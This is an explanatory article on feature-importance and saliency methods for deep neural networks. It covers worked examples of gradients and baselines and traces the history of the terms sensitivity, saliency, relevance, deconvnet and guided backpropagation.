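# Feature-importance explanations for deep networks: how the methods are grouped and named

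## What a feature-importance explanation is

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into one or more numbers, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. The calculation uses thousands or millions of learned parameters, and nobody can follow it by reading them. A feature-importance explanation is one of the most common aids to understanding the calculation. It gives each part of the input a number for how much that part mattered to one output. The parts are usually pixels in a photograph, words in a text, and columns in a table of patient data. Researchers have proposed many ways to compute these numbers, and the methods' names overlap and sometimes conflict.

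In the notation of *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), a trained network $f$ receives an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_N)$ and produces output scores $S_1(x), \ldots, S_C(x)$. For one chosen output $c$, usually the correct class, a feature-importance explanation is a vector $R^c = (R^c_1, \ldots, R^c_N)$ with one score per feature. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) starts from a similarly minimal definition, under which any rule that maps an input and a model to one number per feature counts. This definition specifies the form of the explanation but not what the scores mean. A rule that gave every pixel the same number would qualify, and Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that such a uniform map even meets several of the formal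 conditions researchers have proposed for good explanations.

A heatmap shows the scores laid out in the shape of the input. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) includes one for a photograph that a network classifies as "boat", with the high-scoring pixels in red. When scores can be negative, blue commonly marks the features that count against the class.

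The finished picture doesn't show some of the choices made in producing it. A colour pixel is three features, one per colour channel, so researchers have to merge three scores into one. Ancona and colleagues add them up, while Tomsett and colleagues keep the largest magnitude when they work with gradients. Researchers also have to choose whether to explain a class's raw score or its probability. A classifier usually converts the raw scores for all classes into probabilities that sum to one, so a pixel can raise the probability of "boat" just by lowering the raw score of "ship".

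### A classifier with three pixels

Take a strip of three grey pixels, A, B and C, whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a network that scores how well the strip fits the class "bright". The network consists of layers, and each layer of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and often puts the sum through a simple non-linear function. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Training sets the weights and biases, and here they are already in place:

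$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A - B), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3C), \qquad S = 1 - h_1 + h_2.$$

A forward pass calculates the network's output from its input. For a strip with A = 1, B = 0.5 and C = 0.1, the sum inside $h_1$ is −0.5, so $h_1$ is 0. The other unit gives 0.3, and the score is 1.3.

The gradient is the list of partial derivatives $\partial S / \partial x_i$. Each is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel increases slightly and the others stay fixed. A backward pass computes the gradient by starting with 1 at the output and working back toward the pixels, multiplying by each weight and adding where routes meet. At a ReLU, the signal continues unchanged if the unit's sum was positive in the forward pass; otherwise it becomes zero. The route from $S$ to C crosses a weight of 1, a ReLU that passes the signal, and a weight of 3, so the derivative is 3. Every route to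 A or B crosses $h_1$, whose ReLU blocks the signal, so both derivatives are 0. Several explanation methods keep this backward pass and change only the rule at the ReLU, so their result is no longer a true gradient.

Real classifiers work the same way on a larger scale. Ancona and colleagues trained one on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. It has two hidden layers of 512 units and ten outputs, and with ReLUs it recognises 97.9% of the test digits. A single backward pass computes all 784 derivatives for one digit, while measuring the effect of blanking each pixel in turn takes 784 extra forward passes. This difference in computation has considerably influenced which methods people use.

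The explanation also uses a baseline, a reference input $\bar{x}$ that stands for the absence of the features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies this on the grounds that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The paper recommends a baseline on which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image for object recognition. The black strip fits this recommendation because its score is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

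A baseline has to be an input like any other, so if the baseline is black, a pixel that is black in the photograph looks the same as a missing one. Ancona and colleagues use an all-zero baseline and call the choice reasonable "although arbitrary". Zero does not always mean black. They scaled their MNIST digits so that the background is −1 and the pen stroke is 1, which makes the all-zero image a uniform mid-grey.

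### Three questions behind one heatmap

Someone who asks for a heatmap of the strip may want to know what would change the score, what made up the score, or what the score would be without a given pixel, and these questions have different answers.

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient | Share of the score, against a black baseline | Drop in score if the pixel alone turns black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
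| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

These columns are all correct, but they rank the pixels differently. C is the only pixel that matters by the gradient, but it matters least by share of the score. B is the only pixel that can be blackened on its own without changing the score, because A alone is bright enough to keep $h_1$ at zero.

The gradient measures how the score responds to small changes in the current input. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a network that detects cars. Its gradient shows what makes an image "more/less a car", which is different from what makes it a car. The zeros for A and B show how much the two can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-pixel example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the whole score is due to $x$.

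Disagreement can arise even in a model with no flat regions. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs the second ranked higher, because each extra dollar there adds $10 to the final capital instead of $1.05. An accountant explaining the final $115,000 needs the first ranked higher, because it accounts for $105,000 of the total and the second for only $10,000.

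An explanation of what made up the score divides a total into shares. The shares in the table sum to 1.3, the score of the strip minus the score of the black baseline. They come from averaging the gradient along the straight line from black to the actual strip, as Sundararajan and colleagues propose. Other rules also divide the total exactly, and nothing in the network determines which split is right. For example, another rule brightens the pixels one after another, credits each with the rise in score it produces, and averages over all possible orders, which gives A 0.75 and B 0.25.

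The choice of baseline matters even more. If the baseline is a white strip, which has a score of 4, the explanation has to account for a shortfall of 2.7. All of it is attributed to C, so C's attribution changes from 0.3 to −2.7, while those of A and B drop to zero.

The remaining question is what the score would be without a part of the input. It seems the most concrete of the questions because it describes an experiment. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace it to the familiar habit of imagining that an event hadn't happened and asking whether the outcome would have been the same, and they fit 26 existing methods into a framework built on this idea. Most networks can't accept an input with a part missing, so researchers simulate the removal. Some replace the missing part with a neutral value, some average the output over many values that the feature might have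 taken, and some train a separate model for each subset of features.

These simulations can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that the score for any altered image may fall simply because the image is unlike anything in the training data. The result also depends on the size of the altered piece. In the strip, blackening A lowers the score by 0.5 and blackening B leaves it unchanged, but blackening both lowers it by 1, so the single-pixel effects do not add up to the joint effect. When Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of different sizes over a photograph, only the larger squares produced a heatmap concentrated on the main subject.

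In a linear model with a zero baseline, a feature's share of the prediction equals the drop in the prediction when the feature is removed, which may be why the two are easily confused. The two differ when features interact, as happens in nearly every deep network. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) still sorts the earlier literature by much the same distinction, between measuring sensitivity and decomposing a prediction.

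### Post hoc, local, and the two kinds of box

Surveys of explainable AI classify methods along a few standard axes. The usual position of feature importance on these axes is fairly clear, but some of the terms have more than one meaning.

A post hoc explanation is produced after a model has been trained and does not change the model. The alternative is a model simple or structured enough to need no separate explanation, such as a short decision tree. Christoph Molnar warns in the *Methods Overview* chapter of his online textbook, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, that the line between the two is blurry. For example, multiplying each coefficient of a linear regression by its feature value and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, which most people would classify as a post hoc method.

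A local explanation concerns one decision, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of more than 50 earlier surveys, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) give "Why was this example classified as a car?" as the typical local question and list heatmaps among the typical local answers. In ordinary statistics, "feature importance" often means a global quantity, such as the rise in a model's error over a whole dataset when one column is shuffled. The vector $R^c$ is local because it belongs to a single input. Ancona and colleagues use the terms differently, with "local" referring to a tiny change at the input and "global" to a comparison with a baseline. Both of their categories are local in the standard sense.

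A model-agnostic method works on any model, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. A model-specific method works only on some kinds of model. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), by Bodria and colleagues, bases the distinction on this range of models, while Schwalbe and Finzel base it on access to the model's internals. The two criteria differ slightly for gradients, because computing a gradient requires access to the network's internals but is possible for a great many architectures.

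Schwalbe and Finzel list "black-box" as a synonym for model-agnostic and "white-box" for model-specific, with "grey-box" for methods that need access to part of the model's internals. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses the terms this way, contrasting white-box approaches, which rely on gradients or other internal state, with its own, which only probes the network with masked images. Elsewhere, the terms describe the model instead of the explanation method. *Leaf-Based Plant Disease Detection and Explainable AI* (2024), a survey, counts linear regression and decision trees as white-box models and neural networks as black-box models. Combining the two usages makes a gradient heatmap a white-box explanation of a black-box model, which is correct but not very helpful to a newcomer.

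### Two neighbouring techniques

General surveys often cover two other techniques alongside feature importance, and both are easy to mistake for it.

One method, which Montavon and colleagues call activation maximization, synthesises an image that strongly excites a chosen unit. In its simplest form, the researcher uses gradient ascent on the pixels to find the input that maximises the log-probability of a class minus a penalty on the size of the input, $\log p(\omega_c \mid x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$. Many heatmaps use the same kind of derivatives, which helps to explain why the two are confused. But activation maximization produces an invented picture, which in the simplest version is mostly grey with a few edges and patches of colour, and which concerns the class in general. Montavon and colleagues also consider tying the search to an existing photograph $x_0$ by adding a penalty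 for straying from it. As the penalty grows, the synthetic image converges on the photograph and carries no information of its own. They conclude that it then makes more sense to ask which features of the photograph make it representative of the class, which calls for a feature-importance explanation.

The other technique looks for influential training examples. It estimates how much each training image affected the model or a particular prediction. The scores can explain a single prediction, as a heatmap does, but there is one per training image rather than one per pixel. Schwalbe and Finzel classify influence functions, the best-known version, as explanations of a model's development during training. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) similarly divides post hoc methods into example-based and feature-based ones.

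Setting those two aside leaves one kind of object, which has many names. In *Saliency Maps*, another chapter of his textbook, Molnar lists sensitivity map, saliency map, pixel attribution map, gradient-based attribution, feature relevance, feature attribution and feature contribution. Petsiuk and colleagues use the term importance map. *Salience Maps*, a course page from the Bau laboratory, uses "sensitivity analysis, or salience mapping". Other names in use are deconvolution, relevance propagation and backpropagation-based explanation.

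## Sensitivity, saliency and relevance before 2013

Neural-network researchers were using the terms sensitivity, saliency and relevance around 1990. Sensitivity usually meant a derivative of the network's output, while saliency and relevance usually meant the increase in a network's error from removing one of its parts. None of the terms originally referred to an image showing why a network gave a particular photograph its label.

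### Sensitivity as a derivative

Early papers differ on what the output is supposed to be sensitive to. Hashem (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis for feedforward artificial neural networks with differentiable activation functions*, derived first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Choi and Choi (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis of multilayer perceptron with differentiable activation functions*, used "sensitivity" for a property of the weights. Many sets of weights produce nearly the same behaviour, and Choi and Choi wanted a way to pick a set with low sensitivity.

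Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek, in *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability* (1995), also treated sensitivity as something to keep low. For a network with one layer of hidden units and one output $y$, they gave the derivative for input $e$ as, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_e} = s \sum_i v_i \, h_i(1-h_i) \, w_{ei}.$$

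Here $w_{ei}$ is the weight from the input to hidden unit $i$, $h_i$ is that unit's output, $v_i$ is its weight to the output unit, and $s$ is the slope of the output unit. This is the backward pass from the three-pixel example, except that the hidden units are sigmoids (S-shaped functions with slope $h_i(1-h_i)$) instead of ReLUs.

Dimopoulos and colleagues squared these derivatives and summed them over the inputs and training examples. A large total meant that small changes in the input could change the output sharply, so the network had probably fitted noise in its data. They trained 50 networks on each of four curve-fitting tasks. The correlation between the total and validation error ranged from 0.09 to 0.87. An index that also used second derivatives correlated more strongly with validation error, at 0.66 to 0.96.

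Applied scientists studied sensitivity for a different reason: to learn about their subject from the network. *Sensitivity analysis of artificial neural networks* (1991) is an early medical example, which examines networks that classify recordings of muscles' electrical activity. In ecology, Lek, Belaud and colleagues (1996) trained a network to predict trout abundance from eight environmental variables, then fed it made-up combinations of those variables and recorded the response. They found that elevation was the main factor. The responses resembled field observations, which they took as a reason to trust the model. In chemistry, *Algorithmic approaches for studies of variable influence, contribution and selection* reports a similar check on synthetic data, where the estimated influences closely resembled the functions used to generate the data.

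### Seven methods and a trout stream

Ecologists compared seven of these techniques in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003), applying them to networks that predict the density of brown trout redds, or spawning nests, from habitat characteristics.

| Method | What the researcher does | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
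| PaD | Takes partial derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs | Slope of the output |
| Profile | Varies one input step by step, with the others at fixed values | Shape of the response |
| Perturb | Disturbs the inputs | Effect of the disturbance |
| Weights | Calculates from the connection weights | Strength of the connections |
| Classical stepwise | Adds or eliminates inputs one at a time | Change in error |
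| Improved stepwise a | Deletes an input and its weights from a trained network | Change in error |
| Improved stepwise b | Fixes one input at its mean value | Change in error |

This early taxonomy already separates derivative-based methods from perturbation-based ones, as later surveys of deep networks do. Gevrey and colleagues preferred PaD because it gave the most complete results, and they ranked Profile second. Perturb and Weights ordered the variables well but were unstable. The two improved stepwise methods gave identical results that didn't separate the variables' contributions enough, and the classical stepwise method did worst.

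Nobody knew the true importance of the habitat variables, however, so the comparison could not show which method was right. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) raised this objection and repeated the exercise on simulated data with known relationships. The ranking changed, and the method that used the raw connection weights did best. Its similarity to the true order of importance averaged 0.92, against 0.28 to 0.74 for the others. Garson's algorithm, which is also calculated from the weights and was the method ecologists used most, did worst.

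The winning method multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds the products. In the three-pixel network, it gives 1 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C for every strip. It describes the network as a whole and can't explain individual predictions.

The older term "sensitivity analysis" nevertheless remained in use for partial derivatives of a network's output, for example in *NeuralSens*, a much later software package by Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz.

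### Sensitivity as a share of variance

In engineering, sensitivity analysis often means something else. A variance-based analysis, usually associated with the mathematician Ilya Sobol, lets all the inputs vary over their whole ranges and measures how much of the variation in the output comes from each. For an output $Y$ and an input $X_i$, the basic index is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

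The expectation inside the brackets is the average output when $X_i$ is fixed and the other inputs vary. If the three pixels are independent and every brightness from 0 to 1 is equally likely, C accounts for 93% of the variance of the score. A and B account for about 3% each, and the remaining 1% or so comes from their interaction.

These percentages depend on both the network and the assumed distribution of inputs, so a collection of mostly dark strips would give different percentages. In the earlier example, C had the smallest share of the score only because it was nearly black in that strip. A derivative can be computed from a single input without assuming a distribution.

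### Relevance and saliency in pruning

Pruning means cutting out the parts of a trained network that contribute little to its performance. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1988), proposed a pruning method that scores each hidden or input unit by its relevance,

$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without unit } i} - E_{\text{with unit } i},$$

where $E$ is the error on the training set. Direct measurement takes a pass through the whole training set for every unit. To avoid this, they attached a multiplier $\alpha_i$ to each unit, equal to 1 in normal operation and 0 when the unit is absent, and approximated $\rho_i$ by $-\partial E / \partial \alpha_i$ at $\alpha_i = 1$. For an input unit, this works out as minus the input value times the derivative of the error with respect to that input, added up over the training examples. Montavon and colleagues would later describe relevance in a similar way,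 as sensitivity times "saliency", by which they meant the input value.

The choice of error measure can reverse the ranking of hidden units. Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network in which one hidden unit handled a rule that covered 15 of 16 cases and another handled the single exception. With absolute error, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With squared error, the scores were 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception unit ranked higher. The derivative of a squared error shrinks toward zero as an output approaches its target, so the cases the network had learned best contributed little to the scores.

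Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), defined almost the same quantity for a single weight and called it saliency. It is the change in the objective function, the error that training minimises, when the weight becomes zero. They estimated it from a Taylor series. Changing the weights $u_k$ by small amounts $\delta u_k$ changes the error by

$$\delta E = \sum_k g_k \, \delta u_k + \frac{1}{2} \sum_k h_{kk} \, \delta u_k^2 + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq k} h_{jk} \, \delta u_j \, \delta u_k + \cdots$$

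where the $g_k$ are first derivatives of the error and the $h_{jk}$ second derivatives. After training, the error is at a minimum, so every $g_k$ is zero. Le Cun and colleagues also ignored the cross terms between different weights and everything of higher order. Deleting a weight means $\delta u_k = -u_k$, which leaves a saliency of $h_{kk} u_k^2 / 2$.

This saliency therefore measures curvature. A score based on first derivatives, which the saliency maps of the 2010s use, would be zero for every weight in a fully trained network.

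On a digit-recognition network with 2,578 free parameters, the estimate predicted the actual rise in error well for about the first 800 deletions. With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues could delete up to 1,500 parameters with almost no change in performance. Hassibi and Stork (1992) objected in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* that the method often removes the wrong weights. They used all the second derivatives, including the cross terms.

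Writers soon began to mix the terms "relevance" and "saliency". A software manual page, also titled *Skeletonization* (1995), defines the relevance of a unit as Mozer and Smolensky did and then explains how to compute "the saliency".

### Saliency maps of the brain, and of the eye

*Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps* (Mørch, Kjems and colleagues, 1995) applied saliency to inputs rather than weights, citing *Optimal Brain Damage* for the term. It defined an input's saliency as the change in the cost function, again a training error, when that input is removed. In principle, the researcher retrains the network without the input and compares the errors.

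Their inputs were brain scans from positron emission tomography (PET), an indirect measure of neural activity. Eight people had eight scans each while moving their eyes at different rates, and a network learned to predict the rate from the scan. Each scan contained 34,863 usable voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, far too many to retrain the network for each one. Mørch and colleagues instead used a Taylor expansion to estimate the change in error without retraining. The first-order term alone came close to the change computed directly, also without retraining. The most salient voxels formed a cluster in the visual cortex, consistent with earlier analyses of the same data. For a second network, which distinguished resting from finger movement, the most salient voxels were in the primary sensory-motor cortex.

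The maps look much like modern heatmaps, but each summarises all 64 scans in an experiment. A voxel is salient if the network would fit the training data worse without it. The map doesn't show which voxels produced the prediction for any one person.

In research on human vision, a saliency map shows how conspicuous each location in an image is, independently of any classifier. A well-known model of visual attention by Laurent Itti, Christof Koch and Ernst Niebur (1998) compares each location with its surroundings in colour, brightness and orientation, then combines the contrasts into one map. A red coat in a grey crowd scores highly even if a network recognises the scene from the buildings behind it. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) later introduced class saliency maps for deep image networks. These maps use the gradient of a class score, so they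 measure neither conspicuousness nor a change in training error.

### Relevance in feature selection

Relevance had another meaning in feature selection, the task of choosing which columns of a dataset to give to a learning algorithm. Ron Kohavi and George John published two influential definitions in 1997. A feature is strongly relevant if knowing it changes the probability of some class even when all the other features are known. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but changes the probability when only some smaller set of the other features is known. Both definitions depend on the distribution of the data, not on a trained model.

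A toy problem from Mozer and Smolensky shows how much Kohavi and John's definitions of relevance differ from the one used in pruning. Four inputs have correlations of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with the desired output, and the first alone is enough to predict it perfectly. By Kohavi and John's definitions, the second and third inputs are weakly relevant, because each carries some information when the first is missing. But by the pruning measure their relevance is negligible, because the trained network performs nearly as well without them.

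The connection weights from the four inputs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, so they followed the correlations but poorly reflected what the network depended on. This limits what the result of Olden and colleagues shows, because they scored each method against the relationships in their simulated data. A method that recovers those relationships may still misdescribe what a particular network depends on.

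### The explanation vector

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, turned from whole datasets to single cases. For a model with two classes, let $p(x)$ be the probability it gives the positive class for input $x$. Their explanation of the decision on a particular input $x_0$ is the local gradient

$$\eta_p(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\big|_{x = x_0}.$$

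Each entry keeps its sign, so a feature can count for or against the positive class. With several classes, each entry is a derivative of the probability that the input does *not* belong to its assigned class, so a positive entry counts against that class.

Some classifiers return only a label, which has no useful gradient. For these, Baehrens and colleagues fit a second model that predicts the classifier's labels, then differentiate that model instead. They acknowledge that two classifiers that agree on all the labels therefore receive the same explanation, however differently they work.

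Their main test concerned mutagenicity, the tendency of a chemical to cause mutations in DNA. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a probabilistic method and not a deep network, on 2,000 compounds and computed explanation vectors for another 4,512. Each compound was described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. Nine of ten known toxic substructures had mostly positive gradients, and all five known detoxifying ones had negative gradients. Epoxides, a toxic group in most compounds, had gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained them. This matches an established finding that steroids are immune to their effect, an exception that a single ranking for the whole dataset would have hidden.

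Baehrens and colleagues describe their vector as similar in spirit to sensitivity analysis. Montavon and colleagues list mutagenicity prediction as a use of sensitivity analysis, which they define with the squared derivative. Squaring would have removed the sign, which distinguishes toxic from detoxifying groups in the mutagenicity result.

In work from 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko explained single predictions by leaving features out. Baehrens and colleagues discuss this work, but their abstract somewhat overstates the novelty of their own by saying that only decision trees could already explain individual decisions. They added a definition of explanation based on the gradient, which allows small changes in any combination of continuous features.

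They also described where the gradient fails. At the centre of a cluster of similar cases, the probability of their class may peak, so the gradient is zero even though some feature separates the cluster from its neighbours. Second derivatives can then identify the feature, but not a direction. If the probability is flat over a region, as the score of the three-pixel strip is for A and B, second derivatives don't help either.

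## The first methods for deep image networks, 2013–2016

In 2012, a deep convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won the ImageNet image-classification contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Even specialists had little idea how such networks reached their decisions. Over the next four years, researchers proposed methods for finding out, and they reused old names for several of the new calculations.

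Most of these methods run a convolutional network's operations in reverse. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the products. The sums form a grid called a feature map, whose values then pass through a ReLU. Max pooling shrinks the feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small region. In most networks of the period, the last few layers were fully connected, so each unit received every output of the layer below. These layers turned the feature maps into class scores, which a final softmax function converted into probabilities.

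### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, proposed two methods. The simpler one tests whether a classifier recognises an object itself or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square over a photograph, ran the network once for each position, and recorded the probability of the correct class. If $x_{\setminus P}$ is the photograph with patch $P$ covered, the importance of the patch is the drop

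$$p_c(x) - p_c(x_{\setminus P}).$$

One photograph showed a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's top label became "tennis ball".

Zeiler and Fergus also recorded how strongly a single feature map responded as the square moved. This response and the class probability sometimes depended on different parts of the image. In a photograph of a car, the feature map with the strongest response depended on text on the bodywork, while the class probability depended most on the wheel. A part of the image can therefore activate a feature map strongly without affecting the classification much.

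They called the experiment a "sensitivity analysis" and gave it the heading "Occlusion Sensitivity". It is closer to the perturbation methods that ecologists had used than to the squared gradients also called sensitivity analysis, because it doesn't involve a derivative. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the colour of the square, grey in this experiment, affected which features seemed important. They preferred either a colour chosen by the user or random pixel values, because the network may respond to the edges of a plain square.

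### The deconvolutional network

The other method, the deconvolutional network or deconvnet, starts from one unit in a feature map and works back to the pixels. Its purpose was to show what pattern had excited that unit. Zeiler and Fergus first run the network on an image and set every activation in the chosen layer to zero except the one of interest. They then repeat three steps for each layer on the way down:

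1. Unpooling puts each value back where the maximum was. During the forward pass, "switches" record these positions. If a region held 1, 7, 3 and 2, the returning signal goes to the position of the 7, and the other three positions receive zero.
2. Rectification passes the signal through a ReLU, which removes negative values. Zeiler and Fergus's reason is that feature maps in the network are never negative, so their reconstructions shouldn't be either.
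3. Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

For a layer with all three operations, the signal $R$ moves down by

$$R^{(l)} = F^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{unpool}(R^{(l+1)})\big),$$

where $F^{\top}$ stands for filtering with the flipped filters.

Zeiler and Fergus call the resulting pictures projections or reconstructions. For each feature map, they looked at the nine strongest activations. One map responded to photographs that seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to grass in the background. Projections from Krizhevsky's network revealed faults in its first two layers. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first layer's filters from 11-by-11 to 7-by-7 pixels and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4, and the new network classified images more accurately.

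The deconvnet uses little information about the image it explains. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that this information enters only through the starting activation and the pooling switches. In a network without pooling, the method therefore gives the same pattern for every image, differing only in scale.

### A deconvolution that does not undo a convolution

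In signal processing, deconvolution means undoing a convolution. For example, an astronomer who knows how a telescope blurs a star can estimate the sharp image from the blurred one. Zeiler and Fergus's filtering step is a transposed convolution, the same operation that the ordinary backward pass uses to compute a gradient. They describe the step as a way to "invert" the convolution, but flipping the filters doesn't invert it.

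*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) explains the difference by writing the convolution as a matrix $C$ that multiplies the flattened image. In its example, a 3-by-3 kernel on a 4-by-4 image gives a 2-by-2 output, so $C$ turns 16 numbers into 4. The transpose $C^{\top}$ turns 4 numbers into 16, which restores the input's shape but usually not its values.

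A smaller case is easy to check by hand. A kernel (1, 2) sliding over three pixels corresponds to

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input (1, 0, 3) gives the output (1, 6). Multiplying this output by $C^{\top}$ gives (1, 8, 12), which has the same length as the input but doesn't match it. No operation could recover the input from the output alone, because (5, −2, 4) also gives (1, 6). A true deconvolution would need an extra assumption to choose between the two inputs.

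The name "deconvnet" comes from deconvolutional networks, which Matthew Zeiler and colleagues had introduced earlier as a method of unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in images without labels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) write in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that the earlier model reconstructed the image by solving an optimisation problem, which is closer to the usual meaning of deconvolution. The 2013 method has the same name but uses a single pass through transposed filters instead of optimisation. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), a slightly earlier paper that uses a deconvnet for its pictures, describes the filters more exactly as "the transpose of the feed-forward filters".

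Dumoulin and Visin advise against calling the operation a deconvolution, because in mathematics that word means the inverse of a convolution, but the usage had already spread. *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), a survey, identifies the operation as the backward pass of a convolution but keeps the term "deconvolution" for consistency with the literature. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) still describes the deconvnet as inverting convolutions using the transpose. "Transposed convolution" is now a common name among people who use the operation to enlarge feature maps, as in *Comparison of CNN-based deep learning architectures for unsteady CFD acceleration* (2025), a study of fluid simulations. The explanation method is still usually called deconvolution.

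### The class saliency map

About a month after the deconvnet paper, Simonyan and colleagues proposed a method for ranking the pixels of an image $I_0$ by their influence on the score $S_c$ of a class. They start from a linear model, $S_c(I) = w^{\top} I + b$, in which they take the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. A deep network isn't linear, but close to $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights

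$$w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}.$$

One backward pass computes all of these weights. For a grey image, the saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is the absolute value of its weight. For a colour image, it is the largest absolute value among the three colour channels:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \, |w_{ijk}|.$$

If a pixel has derivatives of 0.2 for red, −0.9 for green and 0.1 for blue, its saliency is 0.9, the largest of the three absolute values. The map therefore does not show that more green would lower the score.

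Simonyan and colleagues called the result an "image-specific class saliency map". They took a high value to mean that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. To test this, they used the maps to draw boxes around objects. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as examples of the object and the least salient 30% as examples of the background, and a colour-based algorithm assigned the rest. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this method had an error of 46.4% with five guesses allowed per image. The winning system had an error of 29.9%, but it was trained on images with the objects' locations marked, whereas Simonyan and colleagues' network was trained only with class labels. The maps therefore clearly carry some information about where objects are. However, a good box doesn't prove that the network based its decision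 on the object, and the colour-based step also helped determine the boxes.

The map leaves out the size of the input. Similarly, the weights in the first section's investment example give the return on another dollar but not each investment's share of the total. Bach and colleagues remark that Simonyan and colleagues use a Taylor series but don't explain why they omit its factor $x - x_0$, the distance from a reference point. Multiplying by this factor would turn a rate of change into an estimated contribution.

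### Guided backpropagation and the rule at the ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet, which reconstructs a pattern, with the saliency map, which is computed by differentiating a score. They found the two calculations almost identical layer by layer. Both use the flipped filters at a convolution and send the signal to the position of the maximum at max pooling. They differ only at the ReLU, where the gradient depends on the sign of the forward value and the deconvnet depends on the sign of the returning signal.

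A third method combined the two rules. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had built a network without max pooling, so it had no switches to record. For the higher layers of this network, the deconvnet didn't produce recognisable images. They therefore let the signal through only if both the forward value and the returning signal were positive, and called the method guided backpropagation. If $z$ is the value entering a ReLU in the forward pass and $R$ the signal arriving from above, the three rules are

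$$\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:} \quad & R \cdot \mathbf{1}(z > 0) \\
\text{deconvolution:} \quad & R \cdot \mathbf{1}(R > 0) \\
\text{guided backpropagation:} \quad & R \cdot \mathbf{1}(z > 0) \cdot \mathbf{1}(R > 0),
\end{aligned}$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Four units are enough to show the difference.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
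| Forward value | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Backward signal | −1 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| Gradient passes | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Deconvolution passes | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Unit 1 is active and lowers the score, but only the gradient shows this. Unit 2 is inactive, so it contributes nothing to the output for this image, but deconvolution still passes a signal of 4 through it.

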